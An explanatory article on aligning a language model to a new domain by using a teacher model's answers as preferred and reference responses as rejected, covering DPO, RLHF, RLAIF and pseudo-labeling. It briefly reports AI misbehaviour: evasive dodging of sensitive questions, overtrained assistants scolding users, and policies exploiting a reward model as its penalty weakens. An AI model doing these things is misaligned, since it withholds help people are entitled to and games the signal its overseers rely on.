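# Using a Teacher Model's Answers as Preference Data to Align a Language Model in a New Domain

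## What problem does this method try to solve?

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one chosen. Developers use it for qualities that people readily recognize but no program can check, such as whether a summary is good. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists it beside two other kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text. One teaches the format of instructions and answers, and the other uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Preference tuning handles what Lambert describes as "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

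Collecting those preferences takes a lot of paid work. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 of the comparisons. The work took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers also had to train the labelers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and keep checking their choices. Suppose a developer has tuned a model on this data and now needs it to summarize news articles, but nobody has ever ranked two summaries of a news article.

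The CNN/DailyMail dataset, a common benchmark for news summarization, holds about 287,000 articles, each with a short set of highlights. It gives the developer prompts (the articles) and reference responses (the highlights) in the new domain, called the target domain. It provides no preferences, because it does not record whether one summary of an article is better than another. Reddit, the source domain, has all three. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) test what a developer can do in this position, with Reddit and CNN/DailyMail as one of their three cases.

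### Learning from examples and learning from comparisons

The obvious thing to do with the highlights is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reference response, a string of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The symbol $y_t$ stands for the token in position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the correct next token. The loss falls as that probability rises.

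SFT does not distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Stiennon and colleagues point out that an invented fact and a harmless synonym both count as departures from the reference. SFT also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) ran SFT on a small model using only the winning answers from a dataset of human preferences, and tracked the probabilities of both the winning and losing answers. Both rose together, as the model was learning to write dialogue in general, good and bad.

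A preference pair contrasts two answers to the same prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In one Reddit post from Stiennon and colleagues' data, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The poster's own summary mentions a three-year relationship and terror. A model's summary leaves out the relationship, keeps the plan to cycle there and describes him as nervous and excited. A labeler comparing two such summaries only has to judge which would better serve a reader who cannot see the post, not write a better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives as a main reason for collecting comparisons that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

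To turn choices into something a model can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

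The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show only relative quality.

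A reward model estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, replacing its final layer with an output that produces a single number, and training it on preference pairs to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $\phi$ is its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset. $P_\phi$ is the Bradley-Terry probability from the formula above, computed with the reward model's scores instead of the hidden ones. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers no person has seen.

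Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, with a restraint:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The average now covers prompts and the model's own answers. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is needed because reward models are imperfect. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened it, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated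 with human judgments.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result: the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given score function $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

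In words, take the starting model and shift probability toward high-scoring answers. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which makes the formula useless as a recipe. But it also runs backward. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

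and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

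The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the probability of an answer now with its probability before training. At the first step the model has not yet changed, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, the loss drops to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$. The gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

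The loss treats a preference pair the same way whether a careful labeler, a careless one or an automatic rule decided that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

### What the other methods need

Karouzos and colleagues compare DPO with four alternatives. Two of them are also offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the first, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO doesn't need pairs, only single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. A developer who has $n$ pairs can split them into $2n$ such examples. The second, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, does need pairs. It adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen one, so it needs only one round of training and no starting model.

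The remaining two are online, meaning the model writes fresh answers during training and learns from their scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for the RLHF objective above. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it for tasks such as simulated robot locomotion and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It alternates between gathering new attempts and updating the model on them. For language models, it needs prompts, a reward model and the preference pairs used to train that reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs the same data in this setting. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, which removes the need for the second network that PPO trains to predict scores.

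In the news example, the developer cannot run any of the five methods on the target domain as it stands. PPO and GRPO come closest because they can use unlabeled news articles as prompts, but the scores would come from a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts.

### Three ways for a domain to differ

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Karouzos and colleagues describe the shift in their setting as one of "style, topic, or implicit preference criteria". These are different problems, which the notation above helps to distinguish.

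A change of topic changes the prompts $x$. Many Reddit posts are about relationships, while newspaper articles cover subjects such as elections and court cases. The hidden score $r(x, y)$ may be the same function in both domains, with faithful summaries scoring higher than unfaithful ones, but the model has been trained on only one region of it and may have learned behaviors that work only there. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying made poor summaries of Reddit posts, but on CNN/DailyMail their labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the dataset's own highlights. The labelers presumably applied the same standard to both. News articles put the main facts at the top and Reddit posts often do not, so a model that had learned to avoid copying on Reddit would write worse news summaries as a result.

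A change of style affects the length, tone and layout of the answers $y$, so a model that judges content very well can still write in the wrong register. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. When given news articles, the models they tuned on this data wrote summaries about half as long as those from models trained on news highlights.

Unlike a change of topic or style, a change of standards changes $r$ itself. Given the same article and the same two summaries, readers in one domain prefer the first and readers in the other prefer the second. A Reddit reader might value a summary that conveys how the poster feels, while a news editor would cut the feeling and add the date. This difference affects which remedies can work. If only topic or style differs, the Reddit comparisons are still correct, and the model needs practice applying them to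 new material. If standards differ, some of the comparisons are wrong for news, and training on more Reddit comparisons would reinforce the wrong standards.

Real cases mix all three, which can be hard to separate. Stiennon and colleagues note that whether a shorter or longer summary is better depends on how a reader trades brevity against coverage, so length involves a standard even though it looks like a matter of style.

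A model trained on preferences from one domain can perform much worse in another. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using DPO on data from the source domain, Reddit, alone. They then had a judge model compare its summaries with the reference responses. The judge preferred the trained model's summary on 89.87% of Reddit posts but on only 58.09% of news articles. Most of this gap existed before any tuning, when the same model won 44.97% of comparisons on Reddit and 15.96% on news. Training on Reddit therefore raised the news win rate by 42 points. The two win rates are also measured against different kinds of reference, the poster's own summary on Reddit and a set of highlights on news. Still, the trained model wins much less often on news, and the developer has no news preferences with which to close the gap.

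The method creates preference pairs by having a larger teacher model write an answer to each prompt in the target domain. The developer marks the teacher's answer as chosen and the reference response as rejected. The smaller student model then trains on these pairs as if people had made the choices. This shortcut grew out of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces people as the source of preferences.

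## Where did the idea of AI-supplied preferences come from?

The teacher method combines two older ideas, RLAIF and pseudo-labeling. Researchers used pseudo-labeling to train image classifiers years before anyone tuned a chatbot on preferences.

### Pseudo-labels in image classification

A developer building an image classifier often has many images and few labels. Dong-Hyun Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed letting the classifier fill in the missing labels itself. For an unlabeled image $x$, the classifier gives each class $k$ a probability $p_k(x)$, and training treats the most probable class as the truth:

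$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; p_k(x)$$

Lee recalculated these pseudo-labels at every update, so a label could change as the classifier improved. The total loss adds the two kinds of data together,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labeled}} + \alpha(t)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

with a weight $\alpha(t)$ that grows during training. In the basic version it stays at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then climbs steadily, reaching 3 at epoch 600. The delay gives the classifier time to learn from the true labels before its own guesses count for anything. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Lee gave a network 600 labeled examples and left most of the rest unlabeled. Adding pseudo-labels cut its error rate on test digits from 8.57% to 5.03%.

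Lee argues that a classifier can learn from its own predictions because images of the same class tend to form clusters, with few images in the gaps between them. Training on pseudo-labels makes the classifier's predictions on the unlabeled images more confident, and the easiest way to make most of them confident is to run the boundary between two classes through a gap. This helps if the clusters match the true classes.

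Training on pseudo-labels does harm when the guesses are consistently wrong. For example, a classifier might learn digits from American handwriting, where a 1 is usually a plain stroke, and then have to read German handwriting, where a 1 often has a long upstroke and looks somewhat like a 7. If it gives a German 1 a 60% chance of being a 7, the pseudo-label is 7. Training on that label pushes the 60% higher and makes other German 1s more likely to get the same wrong label at the next update.

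A common defense is to discard every pseudo-label whose probability falls below a confidence threshold, such as 0.95. This removes the doubtful 1, and the classifier trains on digits it labels with high confidence. As the classifier improves, more digits pass the threshold. Lee's method had no threshold, only the slowly rising weight, but later methods were more selective. *Deep Growing Learning* (2017) describes training a network on a growing set of pseudo-labels selected as reliable, and *SimPLE* (Hu et al., 2021) applies one of its losses only to high-confidence pseudo-labels.

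A confidence threshold can't catch a mistake that the classifier makes with 99% confidence, and a change of domain can produce such mistakes. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Auxiliary Target Domain-Oriented Classifier*, point out that a network trained on source-domain labels is biased toward the source domain, so it gives poor pseudo-labels in the target domain and then spreads the errors by training on them. They instead take the labels from a second classifier built only on target data. For each target image, this classifier finds the most similar target images and averages the network's predictions for them to get the label. The method also gives less weight to a label when the predictions being averaged disagree.

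The preference pairs in the teacher method also have pseudo-labels, since a rule supplies each label and training treats it as true. But the labels don't come from the student and stay fixed during training, so the student's mistakes can't feed back into the data. A systematic mistake in the rule, however, affects every pair to which it applies. The rule also assigns no probabilities to its labels, so the developer can't set a confidence threshold.

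### Constitutional AI

RLAIF applies the same substitution to preferences. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* to train a chat assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. Their previous assistant often dodged sensitive questions because the crowdworkers whose choices it learned from had rewarded evasive answers. Fixing this with human feedback would have required new labels. Bai and colleagues instead wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution.

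The process has two stages. The first starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will answer harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the assistant to criticize its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. In the rewrite, the assistant warns that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers repeat this over a large set of prompts and run SFT on the revisions.

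The second stage produces the AI preferences. The new model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to 1, which produces a soft label. A soft label of 0.6 for (A) and 0.4 for (B) records a slight preference for (A), while a hard label would record only that (A) was preferred.

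With a soft label $p$ for answer A, the reward model's loss on one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores it gives the two answers. This is smallest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$. A label of 0.6 therefore asks for a gap of about 0.4 points between the scores and no more. Under a hard label, $p = 1$, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When they had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by forcing them back into the range from 40% to 60%.

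The researchers made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then ran ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. However, the test was biased toward the AI labels. The researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels used to train the other assistant had been collected earlier and probably rewarded evasion. After too much training, the assistant trained with AI labels also scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

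### A direct comparison with human labels

Because Constitutional AI mixed human and AI preferences, it left open how well AI preferences work alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took pairs of answers from existing human preference datasets and had a model label them again. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model, and the student was PaLM 2 Extra Small.

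For summaries, the labeler's prompt contained instructions, the Reddit post, the two candidate summaries and a request to explain which was better. The researchers added the labeler's explanation to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=", and measured the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the next token being "1" or "2". The soft label for the first summary is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

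The order of the two summaries affected which one the model preferred. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra Small did so in 56%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If a summary gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.

On summaries, the AI labeler agreed with the human choice 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that two people agree on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but the AI labeler was tested only on pairs where the human labeler had been very sure, which probably made agreement easier. On dialogue, the best prompts reached 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

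Each reward model then provided the reward for training a student with reinforcement learning, and human raters ranked the students' answers against the SFT baseline's. The raters preferred both students to the baseline at nearly the same rate and showed no significant preference between the two students.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
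| RLHF over SFT | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF over SFT | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |

The last column estimates which answers the raters would have chosen if all had been the same length. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and SFT summaries 132, and the adjustment removes more than half of RLAIF's lead over SFT on that task. It reduces RLHF's lead by about as much, so the two methods still perform about equally well. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method clearly beat SFT after the adjustment. For harmless dialogue, the raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless, and judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of SFT's.

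Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The gap has since widened. According to Lambert, a human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

In these runs the labeler was much larger than the student, so the student may have improved through exposure to a stronger model rather than through preferences as such. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) later made this criticism of RLAIF in general. Two of Lee and colleagues' experiments are relevant to it. In one, PaLM 2 Extra Small labeled the summaries, making the labeler the same size as the student. Raters preferred the resulting student to the SFT baseline 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% for the large labeler. After the length adjustment, both figures are 59%. This is surprising because the small labeler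 had agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Evidently, a student can learn a good deal from labels that are often wrong, as long as most are right.

Better labels may still help. Lee and colleagues also trained two students on labels from the large model, changing only the labeling prompt. One set of labels agreed with people's judgments 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. Raters preferred the student trained on the second set 59% of the time. With only two students, the result could be due to chance differences between training runs.

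The other experiment on this question removed the reward model. In direct RLAIF, a model reads each answer as the student produces it and rates it from 1 to 10. Its score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities,

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

which the researchers rescale to lie between −1 and 1 and use as the reward. With PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge, direct RLAIF beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. It also beat the student from the same-size experiment in 60% of direct comparisons. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from answers written before training, and becomes less reliable as the student's writing changes. In the dialogue test, the judge and the starting model were the very same model, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger one.

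Lee and colleagues showed that an AI judge's opinion of two answers can help a student about as much as a person's, but none of this work tested a new domain. The summarizing student had already gone through SFT on Reddit summaries before reinforcement learning, and the raters judged it on Reddit posts.

### From judging to presuming

A judge is useful when nobody knows which of two answers is better. If one of them comes from a much stronger model, a developer might guess that it is better without asking a judge.

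Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, based a training method called ALMoST on such a guess. They relied on earlier findings that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and from models whose prompts contain more examples of good behavior. They set up five versions of Meta's LLaMA language models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters and prompts of varying quality, and had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts. They ranked the five answers to each prompt by which version had written them, without looking at the text, and formed preference pairs from the ranking.

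Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are "often wrong", because a large model sometimes writes a bad answer and a small one a good answer. Training a reward model on the raw pairs was unstable, so they applied two filters. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs in which the chosen answer was suspiciously short. The second used a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept a pair only if this model ranked the two answers the same way. Five ranked answers can form ten pairs for each prompt, but the final dataset had only 13,000 pairs. ALMoST therefore did compare the answers, but only to check labels that the rule had already assigned.

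Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on the filtered pairs, used it to select example conversations for SFT, and finished with reinforcement learning. In a test on 80 questions, people preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, ALMoST, to Alpaca 55% of the time. Alpaca was the same size and had learned from the outputs of InstructGPT, a stronger commercial model. But Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on ChatGPT conversations, scored 74.7% on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, while ALMoST scored 68.8%.

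Others took similar shortcuts in 2023, labeling answers as better or worse according to the model or prompt that produced them. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues prompted a single model once to follow a principle such as harmlessness and once to violate it, then automatically preferred the output from the first prompt. In *Contrastive Post-training Large Language Models on Data Curriculum*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues paired answers from stronger and weaker OpenAI models and trained on the pairs with DPO. The chip maker Intel released orca_dpo_pairs, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen answer and LLaMA-13B every rejected one, according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

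The main alternative was to keep using a model as the judge. For UltraFeedback, also from 2023, four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated every answer. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues used these ratings to train the chat model Zephyr. For each prompt, they marked the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, then ran DPO on the pairs. A small model's answer can therefore be chosen if GPT-4 rates it highest, whereas in orca_dpo_pairs LLaMA-13B's answer is always rejected, even if GPT-4 misread the question.

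The method for new domains takes AI supervision from RLAIF but drops the judge model that would compare the teacher's answer with the reference response. This saves a step and avoids the judge's biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first. It also loses the soft labels that helped in Constitutional AI. In effect, DPO treats the teacher's answer as preferred with probability $p = 1$ in every pair, even when it is no better than the reference or worse.

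The assumption about which response is better has also changed. ALMoST and orca_dpo_pairs rely on the assumption that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker one's. The new-domain method relies on the assumption that a model's response is better than the reference response, which a person usually wrote. Comparisons of large and small models don't settle whether that is true. Some evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose raters preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 79% of the time. But that student had been trained to summarize with reinforcement learning, while a teacher in a new domain has had no such training for its task.

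### What developers do now

Current models use both kinds of label. Lambert writes in the November 2026 edition of his textbook that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a leading model rates other models' answers. Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2024, used an expanded version of the UltraFeedback recipe and added answers from the model being trained.

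In 2025, Ai2 and Hugging Face revived the practice of labeling answers by which model wrote them, for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 respectively. Both took their chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and their rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. The two teams chose this pairing independently. The theory behind it, called delta learning, is that the quality gap between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

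Some developers now have a model write a checklist, called a rubric, for each prompt, and a judge model uses it to score answers during reinforcement learning. If a user asks for five museum artifacts, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture. Anthropic's post *Claude's Constitution* described its assistant Claude as "trained with Constitutional AI", and the company still uses that method with an updated constitution.

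Developers still use human preferences. Nvidia has combined them with AI feedback in its Nemotron models, and Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard their human data as a major advantage. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preferences as noisy but with little bias, and AI preferences as the reverse. Averaging over thousands of pairs tends to reduce noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that every pair shares. In Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both answers in a pair come from the same family of models, so they probably differ less in style. When the rejected answer is a newspaper's highlights or a Reddit user's summary, the student also learns to prefer any habit that distinguishes the teacher's writing from the rejected text.

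## How is the preference dataset built?

For their teacher, Karouzos and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Their students, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, are about a tenth of that size. The procedure is the same for all three of their target domains, which are news summaries, cooking advice and responses to requests involving violence:

1. Take a prompt $x$ from the target domain, along with its reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$.
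2. Put the prompt inside a fixed instruction and have the teacher write three answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, with at most 512 tokens each.
3. Discard any empty answer.
4. For each remaining answer $y_i$, add the preference pair $(x, y_i, y_{\text{ref}})$ to the dataset, with $y_i$ as chosen and $y_{\text{ref}}$ as rejected.
5. Repeat for every prompt, then rearrange the pairs into the format that the training method needs.

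Step 4 assigns the labels without any person or model first comparing the two answers. Karouzos and colleagues had a judge model compare 200 of the pairs to check the method, but they kept every nonempty answer regardless.

The three answers differ because the teacher picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones. Two settings control how random the choice is. The temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

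$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.7$, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 69%, 26% and 5%. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 90%. The first two add up to 95%, so the third drops out. Because these settings limit randomness, three summaries of one article will usually share their main points and differ in wording and detail.

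### One article, worked through

The Hugging Face page for the CNN/DailyMail dataset shows one of the dataset's shorter articles, about an American woman who died aboard the MS Veendam, a cruise ship that had just docked in Rio de Janeiro. Forensic doctors were investigating. The ship's doctors told police that she was elderly and had diabetes and hypertension, and that 86 other passengers had come down with diarrhea earlier in the trip.

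The reference response consists of two highlights: "The elderly woman suffered from diabetes and hypertension, ship's doctors say" and "Previously, 86 passengers had fallen ill on the ship, Agencia Brasil says". The woman's death is in neither highlight, presumably because it was in the headline above them.

Suppose the teacher writes these three summaries, which are invented for illustration:

- **A:** "An elderly American woman died aboard the cruise ship MS Veendam, which docked in Rio de Janeiro on Tuesday. She had diabetes and hypertension. Another 86 passengers had fallen ill earlier in the trip."
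- **B:** "The article discusses the death of an American tourist on a Holland America cruise ship. Forensic doctors are investigating. The ship's doctors said that she was elderly and had diabetes and high blood pressure, and that 86 other passengers had suffered from diarrhea before she died."
- **C:** "An American woman died of an illness that spread to 86 other passengers on a cruise ship bound for Rio de Janeiro."

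This produces three preference pairs, with summaries A, B and C each preferred over the highlights. Summary C is wrong, since the article doesn't give a cause of death, but no step in the procedure checks for such mistakes.

Karouzos and colleagues trained their models with TRL, a software library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* lists the format that each training method in the library expects. For this article, the records are:

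| Training method | What one record contains | Records |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The article and one teacher summary | 3 |
| DPO and ORPO | The article, a teacher summary as chosen and the highlights as rejected | 3 |
| KTO | The article, one summary and a label, desirable or undesirable | 6 |
| Reward model | The same pairs as for DPO | 3 |
| PPO and GRPO, after the reward model | The article alone | 1 |

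The SFT data doesn't include the highlights. Splitting each of the three pairs in two gives the six KTO records, and a function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* does this automatically. Unless the developer removes the duplicates, three of the six records are identical, each containing the highlights marked undesirable. PPO and GRPO use the pairs only through the reward model.

Karouzos and colleagues use the teacher's answers twice, first to train the student with SFT and then as preference data for DPO. DPO therefore starts from a student already trained to write like the teacher.

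The procedure can produce up to 861,339 pairs, or 1,722,678 records for KTO, from the 287,113 training articles in CNN/DailyMail. The safety dataset has only about 6,800 target prompts, so it can produce at most about 20,400 pairs.

### What the teacher's instructions contribute

Step 2 is the one place where a person describes what a good answer looks like. For news, the instruction asks for a summary that is "accurate, comprehensive, well-structured, and appropriately concise". For cooking questions, it asks for advice with the same four qualities. The cooking version doesn't mention cooking, and the news version doesn't describe what newspaper readers want.

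As a result, the teacher gets information about the domain only from the article or question. This may be enough when a domain differs in topic, but when it differs in its standards, the teacher has to rely on what it learned in training. The goals of being "comprehensive" and "concise" can also conflict, and the instruction leaves the teacher to balance them. The highlights in CNN/DailyMail average 56 tokens, while the teacher may use up to 512. If an editor wants two short sentences and the instruction doesn't ask for them, the teacher may write a longer summary, and the dataset will still label it as preferred.

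The safety instruction is far more specific. The teacher must acknowledge the need or curiosity behind a request without judging the user, firmly refuse to provide harmful content, redirect the user toward safe and legal alternatives, and offer useful information rather than a bare refusal. For example, if a user asks how to hurt a coworker, the teacher should decline, acknowledge the user's anger, and explain how to report a conflict at work.

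People therefore still specify the preference, but they do so in a paragraph of instructions instead of thousands of comparisons. Constitutional AI used its written principles both to revise answers and to judge them, while Karouzos and colleagues give their instructions only to the model that writes the answers. If the teacher fails to follow the instructions and helps with a harmful request, its response still enters the dataset as the chosen answer.

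Such failures can be common. In *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024), the teacher model, Mixtral, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer and then rewrote it. The rewrite was meant to be the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one. About 18% of the rewrites failed a safety check by another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral is an older model, and the prompts included templates written to defeat safety training, so the rate for a current teacher on ordinary requests could be much lower. But a developer who labels answers by source would have to check some of them to find out.

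### Scoring the answers before pairing them

One remedy is to keep the label by source and adjust it with a judge's scores. Gallego had a judge score both answers in each pair, $s_w$ for the rewrite and $s_l$ for the draft, and turned the scores into a soft label:

$$\tau = \frac{s_w}{s_w + s_l}$$

If the rewrite scores 4 and the draft scores 1, then $\tau = 0.8$. The DPO loss uses this label in the same way that Constitutional AI's reward model loss used soft labels. Gallego also proposes a simpler rule that sets $\tau = 1$ when the rewrite scores higher and $\tau = 0$ otherwise. This rule corrects pairs in which the draft scores higher than the rewrite, but it also trains the student to prefer the draft when both answers are equally unsafe.

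The adjusted loss raised the average safety score of one student, Zephyr 7B, from 0.86 under ordinary DPO to 0.96, where 1 means every answer was safe. A second student's score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The same judge scored the training pairs and the test answers, which favors the adjusted method.

A developer can also drop the label by source and let the scores decide which answer wins. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, did this with a mixture of human and model answers. Their prompts come from math tutoring conversations in which a pupil has made a mistake and the tutor has to reply. For each one they collected four replies, from a human tutor, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and gave each reply the score

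$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda) r$$

The number $y$ is another model's estimate of the chance that the pupil's next answer will be correct. The number $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of teaching quality from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two have equal weight.

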